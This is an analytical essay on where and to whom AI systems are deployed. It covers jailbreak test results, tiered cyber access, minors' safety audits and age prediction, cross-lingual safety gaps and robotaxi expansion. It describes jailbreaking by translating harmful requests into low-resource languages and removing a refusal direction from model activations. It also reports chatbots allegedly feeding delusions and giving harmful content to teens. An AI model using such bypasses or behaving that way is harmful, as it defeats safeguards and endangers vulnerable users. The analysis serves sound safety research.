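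### Jailbreak tests as a substitute for real attackers

Vetted users almost never attack a model, so before opening access a developer has to attack it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by a factor of nearly five.

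OpenAI built the tests, ran them and published the result, so the figures haven't been independently confirmed. The tests may also put older models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch, explains that attacker models generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models. If OpenAI built the cyber tests the same way, some of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This helps check whether Astra has merely learned to recognize familiar attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison with Sol fairer.

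An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or a 59% chance of getting through at least once. For Sol, the same calculation gives over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. OpenAI also runs filters in production that the system card's jailbreak tests leave out, and someone who keeps trying may lose the account. So 59% is only an illustration, but it shows why a refusal rate that looks high can be inadequate for a public service with determined attackers. The system card includes tests in which an attacker model adapts over several turns, and it counts a success for the defence only if every attempt fails. Those are closer to what a public launch will face.

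### GPT-6.2 Astra: open to subscribers, closed to Daybreak Blue

OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at staying within the scope of its instructions, Bloomberg (2026) reported when GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. This time ordinary subscribers didn't have to wait. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) listed Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, along with developers using the API, as having access from the first day.

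According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company had tightened access to the more permissive configurations and would offer reduced cyber refusals only to Daybreak Red customers at launch. OpenAI had also seen jailbreak resistance get worse in both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response. The 91.5% figure for GPT-6 Astra can't be assumed to apply to its successor.

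After the November launch, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak gave these settings:

| Access | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Reduced refusals | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |

In November, Blue customers still got Astra with the same safeguards as everyone else. The September plan to give them its advanced cyber functions had not yet gone ahead, though OpenAI said it was working on it. This also makes it rather odd that the note on Astra's cyber results describes them as reflecting Blue access.

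### Who chooses the early users

Tiered access denies access to honest people outside the chosen group, and a defender who follows the rules may get less help than an attacker who finds one jailbreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

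The other complaint is about who has the power to choose users. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in June, Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The company argued that this level of oversight should not become permanent because it would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners.

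Anthropic's announcement of 2 June contains the best reply to the case for wider access. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Until then, a restricted release gives defenders a head start, whereas an open one would give attackers the same access. Anthropic also chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also argued that defenders were now held back by checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than by finding them. Giving the model to many more people might therefore uncover flaws faster than anyone could deal with them.

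This is a good argument for a temporary restriction if defenders use the time well, but it's a weaker defence of any particular list. Anthropic concedes that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced tools, but as of June it had admitted about 200 organizations. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners, and a competitor left off the list could reasonably feel that Anthropic had favoured its rivals. Altman's objection also applies to his own company, since OpenAI decides who gets Daybreak, and independent researchers generally can't apply for Red, however skilled they are.

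Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers. They consider developers unverified, though fast, and think regulators have authority but move slowly. An independent body could at least publish its criteria and would have no product to sell. It would still have to judge who is trustworthy, with the same shortage of evidence about how people outside the vetted group would behave.

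## Minors and vulnerable users

When a product opens to the public, its users include children and people who are ill, grieving or in crisis. The average failure rate, p, can hide a much higher rate among these users. Suppose an assistant fails 1 time in 200 for most people and 1 time in 5 for people in severe distress, who account for 1% of conversations. The average is then 0.7%, close to the 0.5% rate for most people, and a developer who watches only the average will conclude that the assistant works.

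The same answer can also harm one person more than another. A 1,400-calorie meal plan is ordinary advice for many adults who want to lose weight, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old with a history of eating disorders who has started to faint after sports practice. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* tested two chatbots on questions from fictional adolescents about eating, weight and appearance. The answers were friendly and often discouraged drastic action, but the chatbots didn't ask for context, so they had little chance of telling a risky request from a routine one.

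A child's consent also counts for less than an adult's. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission but doesn't check for it at sign-up, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 audit by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The share of harm that someone prevents or undoes, r, may also be lower for minors and vulnerable adults. A teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot, or an adult whose delusion it has confirmed, may see no reason to complain, whereas a customer who gets the wrong refund usually notices and complains.

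### Why short tests miss long use

Most people don't announce a crisis in one clear message. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios around the same 21-turn everyday conversation. The simulated user gave the same cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse either all at once or gradually.

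The study covered six models and more than 7,400 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had a smaller gap between the two conditions than other models, but they still met the study's standards less often when cues were dispersed (59–87% of conversations) than when they were concentrated (68–97%). Opus 5, the best performer, fell short in 13% of the conversations with dispersed cues. If the 97% is also its score, it fell short in only 3% when the same information was concentrated.

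Twenty-one turns is still very short compared with some teenagers' use of companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) cites reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on Character.AI, which hosts millions of user-made characters. Common Sense Media (2026) reports that more than half of American teenagers regularly chat with AI companions, and that nearly a third find these conversations at least as satisfying as talking with real-life friends.

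*What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in parents' and teenagers' forums on Reddit. Teenagers raised attachment and dependence more often than any other risk, and parents raised them at a similar rate. People who post about a problem aren't a random sample, so this doesn't show how common dependence is. A test that scores one answer at a time would miss dependence, because a harmful habit can form even when every reply is harmless.

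### By decision, by tolerance or unseen

Some children enter an envelope because the developer decides to admit them. In 2025, Google began opening its Gemini assistant to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through its parental-control service, Family Link. Because Google knows these users are children, it can build a version for them, test it before launch and count what goes wrong. Even so, Common Sense Media rates Gemini Under 13 as High Risk on its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page.

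Other developers allow minors to use a product built for everyone. ChatGPT's terms accept users from the age of 13, and for a long time OpenAI had no separate version for teenagers. In a survey cited by Common Sense Media, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds named ChatGPT as a chatbot they had used. Sometimes a new feature reaches children through a product they already have. CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search* reported in July 2026 that users cannot opt out of the AI answers in Google Search, and that these answers repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis.

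Some users are also vulnerable in ways the developer can't see. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* examined 25 chatbots. Thirteen set a minimum age of 18, but only 9 of the 25 had any way to verify age. A child can pass as an adult on the others by entering a false birth year.

Adults in crisis are harder to identify than children, because no document shows that someone is in crisis and a person may enter one halfway through a conversation. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026, a federal judge let the suit go ahead alongside a separate one over his mother's death, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Age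 checks would not have helped, because Soelberg was an adult. OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million users a week may show signs of suicidal planning, which suggests that adults in crisis are too numerous to treat as an exception.

### How age prediction and age verification work

Age prediction estimates a user's age from behaviour, while age verification checks a face or an identity document. OpenAI began rolling out prediction in January 2026 and uses verification mainly to correct its mistakes. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* and the company's launch announcement describe the process:

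1. A new user gives a date of birth. Anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 goes into ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and extra features on the ordinary product.
2. For other accounts, a model looks at signals such as the topics the user discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed.
3. If the model predicts that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT switches on the teenage protections and notifies the user. The account stays active.
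4. An adult can contest the prediction through Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it has both, it checks that the faces match.
5. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate and deletes the images within seven days. If the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the protections and stops predicting that person's age.

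Predictions can change as a user's behaviour changes, so an account that has been in the adult version for months may still move.

### Two kinds of error

A predictor's sensitivity is the share of minors it identifies as minors, and its specificity is the share of adults it identifies as adults. Suppose a service has one million users, 10% of them minors, and its predictor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

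| | Treated as under 18 | Treated as adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The predictor misses 10,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults, so a third of the people in the teenage version are adults. Although the predictor is more accurate for adults, it restricts this many because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

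The developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If a more cautious setting raised sensitivity to 95% but lowered specificity to 85%, the service would miss 5,000 minors and restrict 135,000 adults. It would restrict 18 more adults for each additional minor it found.

Verification mostly corrects the error of restricting adults. If four fifths of the 45,000 restricted adults verify their age, 9,000 remain in the teenage version. The 10,000 missed minors have the less restricted product and little reason to report the mistake. This is an argument for a cautious setting, since adults can verify their age to leave the teenage version. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected to giving up privacy to escape a restriction they should never have had.

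The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. Keegan, citing the Wall Street Journal in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, reports that the company's age estimation classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder gives a figure of about 100 million weekly users under 18, so the system would misclassify about 12 million of them if the 12% is a share of all minors. OpenAI's expert council on mental health unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it. An error rate that was tolerable for the old adult version might not have been tolerable for one with erotica.

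Common Sense Media tested the predictor by registering several accounts as 19-year-olds and running about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as locker combinations, middle-school homework and starting puberty. The predictor moved none of the accounts to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim.

A system with 90% sensitivity would miss all three accounts only once in 1,000 tries if the accounts were independent. These weren't, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time. The test doesn't give a reliable error rate, but it shows that stating an age in conversation isn't enough to switch on the protections, which seems fairly easy to fix.

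### What audits of crisis responses have found

Chatbots have become better at responding to explicit statements about suicide, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review. They gave crisis resources in most tests with realistic teenage language. But the review cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm got harmful content 44% of the time.

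Common Sense Media found a similar split when it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025. It credited the companies with progress on suicide prevention but reported failures on anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Better handling of suicide risk, the most obvious danger, was therefore not a reliable sign that a chatbot would handle the other conditions well.

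The most detailed audit is of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media had already run its tests in July and early August, and it repeated them after the launch, for more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, and chose 201. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT responded to those 201 as follows:

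| Response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in responses with any resource, from 77% to 74%, amounts to about six prompts and may be noise. The drop in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to noise. Referrals fell from 63% to 3% of responses on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, though they rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. Before the launch, virtually every ChatGPT response to a crisis prompt also contained at least one follow-up question, compared with 13% afterwards. Many of the earlier questions checked whether the user was in immediate danger.

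The teenage settings may not have caused these changes. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and late September, and Common Sense Media says its test can't separate the two effects. The auditors also didn't calculate how well their raters agreed. Their prompts are not a sample of what teenagers type, so the 74% doesn't measure ChatGPT's success rate in ordinary use.

Clinicians judged many of ChatGPT's responses sound in substance. ChatGPT also refused every explicitly romantic or sexual roleplay and generally didn't give out self-harm methods. Common Sense Media still rated the product an Unacceptable Risk, mainly because it missed the nonprofit's 95% threshold for detecting crises involving suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania. The nonprofit has ties to the AI industry, since its testing institute takes money from AI companies, among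 other funders, and the nonprofit joined forces with OpenAI on youth AI safety in January 2026.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) runs the same scenario with different teenage responses, including resistance to the chatbot's advice. Fixed prompts leave out these reactions, so an assistant that suggests a counsellor once and gives up when the teenager objects would pass a single-prompt test.

### Parental controls

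OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can manage some settings and block ChatGPT during "Quiet Hours". The parent can't read conversations but may get an alert in what OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) calls "limited high-risk situations". At the August launch, OpenAI promised to add eating disorders to these alerts, and it did so in September.

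To find out what triggers an alert, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new linked accounts and had testers play four teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but none triggered an alert. Common Sense Media received four alerts over weeks of wider testing. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour.

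Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that, so part of the test was probably invalid, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

The controls also depend on the teenager's cooperation. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time or get around Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. Common Sense Media says that, in its experience with social media, parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

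More sensitive alerts wouldn't necessarily be safer. *SAFE-Teen* notes that adolescents often fear that telling a professional about a problem will lead to a call to their parents. A teenager who expects an alert may say nothing or open an adult account. An alert could also make things worse for one of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers, who lives with an abusive father. But a system that doesn't send alerts leaves parents believing that someone is watching. In Common Sense Media's tests, explicit disclosures to some mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes, which suggests that a much faster response is possible in such cases.

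### The Raine case and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that year, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and, in a court filing quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

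No verdict on these claims had been reported by late November 2026. A lawsuit is weak evidence of what a chatbot caused, because each side selects excerpts from long conversations and nobody can observe what would have happened without those conversations. It can still uncover internal documents and complete chat logs that no outside audit could get.

The defence of "unforeseeable use" is relevant to how an envelope is defined. If a developer knows that many of its users are teenagers and that some are in distress, it can't exclude teenagers in distress from the envelope just by prohibiting certain uses in its terms. Whether it is legally responsible for them is for the courts to decide.

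State governments have since sued OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion, according to *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Its complaint cites the October audit of ChatGPT for Teens, so the lawsuit and the audit shouldn't count as two independent findings about crisis referrals.

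### Character.AI withdraws open-ended chat from minors

In October 2025, after several lawsuits from families, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that further (Fortune, 2025). The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users.

Character.AI removed the combination of minors and open-ended chat from its deployment envelope, but kept minors on the platform and open-ended chat for adults. Minors could still do other things, such as make videos. According to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, the company also added Stories, in which the user chooses how a plot develops.

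The company's reason was unusual. It said in a statement that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If long use is the danger, better filters won't remove it, and a developer has to limit the chat itself.

The withdrawal only affects users whom the company identifies as minors. Character.AI announced a new age-assurance system along with the ban, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes its enforcement as weak and says that, anecdotally, young people still get in. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle several of the families' suits (Fortune, 2026). Settling means that no court will decide in those cases whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

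### Regulators and a California law

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The inquiry, which was still under way in January 2026, is meant to gather information and is not itself an accusation of lawbreaking. The state lawsuits of 2026 have threatened OpenAI more directly.

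California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for dealing with suicidal content. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit material and, at least every three hours, remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The extra duties apply to users the operator *knows* to be minors, so they may not cover the 10,000 missed minors in the example above. It's also unclear how much the reminders help. *Debate*, an academic argument for designing chatbots as a bridge to mental health care, says there is no clear evidence that problematic use comes from believing a chatbot is human.

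Break reminders can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Common Sense Media saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, both in single chats with over 150 messages. Testers who spent three hours in many shorter chats saw none, apparently because the software tracked the length of each chat rather than the total time spent.

### Access or exclusion

OpenAI defends access by arguing that many students have nobody at home to help when they get stuck, and that a chatbot can fill the gap by guiding them through the problem. A similar argument applies to distress. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* points out that chatbots can encourage young people to discuss sensitive subjects anonymously, without fear of judgement. *Debate* adds that many adolescents can't get psychotherapy on their own, so a chatbot that only refers them elsewhere may leave them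 with nothing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on AI companions. Some users in the study supported limits for minors but thought a sudden total ban would take away comfort and creative outlets.

Excluding minors can be justified even if chatbots are useful. Common Sense Media recommends turning off teenagers' access until independent tests show that the advertised protections work. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right when the possible harm is a child's death. The benefits of AI companions are also uncertain. Common Sense Media cautions that claims they relieve loneliness rest on "shaky ground".

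Whether exclusion reduces harm depends on where the excluded users go. Take the 100,000 minors from before, with 90,000 in the teenage version and 10,000 in the adult one. Suppose the service bans minors, and a third of the 90,000 return with false ages that the predictor doesn't catch. There are now 40,000 minors in the adult version and 60,000 off the service. If a is the average harm to a minor in the adult version and t is the average harm in the teenage version, the ban reduces total harm when

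40,000a < 90,000t + 10,000a

that is, when a is less than three times t. This ignores the benefits of access and any harm on other services the minors might turn to, both of which count against a ban.

So the better the teenage version protects its users, the weaker the case for a ban, because a ban pushes some teenagers out of a version much safer than the adult one. If its protections do little, a and t are nearly equal and the ban looks better. The audits suggest that ChatGPT's teenage version protects well against sexual roleplay but is much less reliable at recognizing a crisis, so the case for a ban may differ between those two risks. The case for exclusion is strongest for open-ended companion chat, where the harm may come from the activity itself, and much weaker for help with algebra.

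## Moving into new countries, languages and physical surroundings

When a company deploys an AI system in a new country, the language, physical surroundings and law usually change together, but they affect different terms of the expression for expected harm, n × p × s × (1 − r).

A new language mainly raises p, because models tend to make more mistakes and refuse fewer dangerous requests in languages that were rare in their training data. It also lowers r if the filters and reviewers don't understand the language well. New physical surroundings can raise p for machines that sense and move, and can raise s if the roads are faster or more crowded. A new legal system mainly changes s, since the same mistake may bring a larger fine or more compensation. It can also raise p by forbidding an answer that was acceptable in the previous country.

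In Ireland, the expected harm from the energy supplier's refund assistant is 5 cents per conversation (1 error in 200, at €40 each, with three quarters of the loss prevented). Suppose that in Germany the error rate doubles because the assistant confuses German tariff terms and misreads photographs of unfamiliar meters. Suppose also that compensation required by German law raises the cost of an error to €60, and that the clerk, who reads German slowly, prevents only 60% of the loss. Expected harm rises to 24 cents per conversation, nearly five times as much, although no single factor has more than doubled.

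A supplier that sees only the total can't tell how much of the increase the language caused. It could find out more cheaply by offering the assistant in Polish to its Irish customers, since the law and the meters would stay the same. To test the effect of the law separately, it could open in Northern Ireland, where the language is the same.

### Why safety training transfers unevenly between languages

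Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using mostly English examples, and expect the training to work in other languages too. It works much better in some languages than in others. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if there is little text in it to train on.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, researchers translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages. GPT-4 complied with 79% of them, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures don't describe current models, but later work finds the same pattern in newer ones.

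*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. It classed ten languages, including English and Japanese, as high-resource because each made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It classed six languages with less than 0.1% each as low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

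| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The seven languages in between, including Arabic and Hindi, averaged 78.9%. Another AI model judged which responses were refusals. People checked 600 of its verdicts and agreed with 92.5% of them. The model more often counted a refusal that hadn't happened than missed one that had, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

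A model might fail to refuse because it doesn't recognize a request in Khmer as harmful, or because it recognizes the harm and answers anyway. Both look the same from outside, so Aziz and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, μ_H, and for harmless ones, μ_N, and calculated

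v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The double bars mean the length of the difference, so v is a direction of length 1 that points from harmless to harmful. The harmfulness score of a prompt with activations h is h · v, which measures how far the prompt lies in that direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the activations, refusals of harmful high-resource prompts fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The direction therefore both predicts which prompts are harmful and affects whether a model refuses.

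The same direction still detected harmful prompts in low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when the score passes 5, and harmful prompts average 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, while harmless ones average 2 and 0. The scores still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in Swahili, but the model will answer most of the harmful prompts because few score above 5.

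If this is right, repairs could require few resources. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that strengthens the harmfulness signal when a prompt looks harmful and removes it otherwise, and they tuned it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. In the six low-resource languages, the models then refused harmful prompts 54.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with about 34 points without any repair. Some harmful prompts still got answers even after the researchers strengthened the signal.

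*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from tests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most combinations of language and model. The paper agrees with Aziz and colleagues that models can represent what a request means without refusing it, but rejects the idea that models use one representation of harm across all languages. The two papers measure different signals, so both sets of results could be correct. A few dozen examples per language may restore many refusals if a usable harm signal is already there, but otherwise developers will need much more safety training in each language.

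### What the AI safety institutes found

AI safety institutes and similar offices from nine governments, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language, and the institutes newly translated more than 6,000. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions.

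Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. For both models, the results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards were slightly weaker than in English even in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks.

This gap is far smaller than the 44 points that Aziz and colleagues measured, but the tests differ. The institutes included innocent prompts, which a model can answer acceptably without refusing, and only one of their languages, Kiswahili, is among Aziz and colleagues' six low-resource languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the institutes' Kiswahili results also varied by up to 31 percentage points between the two models. A developer therefore can't infer how its own model will behave in a language from that language's resource level.

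Vij and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise used one run for most languages and few reviewers. Many of the translations were also too literal. For example, leaving an English name in a Malay prompt produces a mixture of languages that few real users would type. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis but didn't choose the models or define the measures, so harms that matter in Kenya but weren't on the shared list may have gone untested.

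The joint test also bears on r. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. A monitor that looks for the warning would record such an answer as safe. The institutes found an AI judge promising as a first check but still wanted people to review its verdicts, especially in subtle cases. Refusal counts can also mislead. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a 2026 test in 12 Indian languages in which requiring answers in a rigid data format raised the number of refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

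The institutes have since extended the method to AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks in English and eight other languages, and uses two AI judges instead of one. Many deployments lack such evidence. *LSR* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for West African languages, argues that companies are deploying frontier systems in health, law and government across Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries without safety tests in the languages spoken there.

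### Attackers can already choose their language

For deliberate misuse, weak safeguards in Swahili are usually a problem even before a product opens in Kenya. If the model accepts any language, an attacker in Dublin can put a request through a translation tool and then translate the answer back, as the 2023 researchers did. Keeping the product out of Kenya does little to fix this weakness, because it is already inside the existing envelope.

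Opening in Kenya mainly adds people who encounter the weakness by accident. A Swahili speaker who asks a medical question may receive an answer that the model would have refused or qualified in English. The many new users like this raise the average p. If the support staff work only in English, complaints are also less likely to reach anyone who can act on them.

Language and country need separate limits. A developer can decline to answer in languages it hasn't tested, wherever the user is, or translate each request into English before filtering it. Declining shuts out people who speak only untested languages, while translating makes the filter depend on the quality of the translation.

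### Driverless cars in a new city

A driverless car in a new city encounters different junctions, weather, road markings and driving habits. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, maps a new city's streets and drives them with a person behind the wheel before it carries passengers there. These drives can reveal common problems but provide very little evidence about fatal crashes, because those are rare.

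US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. At two million miles a month, that would take more than ten years in a single city. A company can't wait that long, so it has to rely on its record elsewhere and argue that the new city is similar enough. That argument is reasonable if both cities are sunny and have wide roads, but not if only one of the cities gets snow.

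Comparing a fleet with human drivers also requires an adjustment for where it drives. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving in the centre, a fair human benchmark weights the two rates by the robotaxis' own mileage:

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2

A robotaxi fleet with 3 crashes per million miles could have a crash rate 7% higher than the city average but 42% lower than that of people driving the same mix of streets. In its published comparisons, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, both between cities and within them. Without this adjustment, a company could improve its apparent record by expanding into quiet suburbs.

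Waymo opened to the public in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, having already opened in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. That autumn its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their warning signals on, and in December the company recalled its software. Austin's school district had counted about 20 violations and reported more after Waymo updated the cars.

This failure may predate the move to Austin and only have been detected there. Traffic has to stop for school buses in every state, including those where Waymo already operated. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could document each violation. If the fault is older, the p that Waymo had measured in its earlier cities was too low, and the company had reason to check its cars' behaviour there as well as in Texas.

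### Features held back by law

A developer can withhold a feature in one country by attaching a setting to each account and checking the user's registered country, payment card or network address. Travellers and people who disguise their location will sometimes get access, but the method is good enough for most commercial and regulatory purposes.

In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its Meta AI assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta kept offering the assistant in the United States, and in March 2025 it began a launch in 41 European countries, at first with text chat only. The regulator's objection concerned Meta's use of people's data and did not depend on the assistant performing worse in Europe. The difference between the two envelopes therefore reflects European privacy law and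 is almost no evidence about the assistant's failure rate.

Meta could comply without shutting off Americans because it could identify European accounts well enough. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to impose a limit, but the company had no comparable way to tell which accounts the limit covered.

### The order to cut off foreign nationals

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

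The letter was an export control, which normally restricts sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated remote access to the model as an export, even though it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

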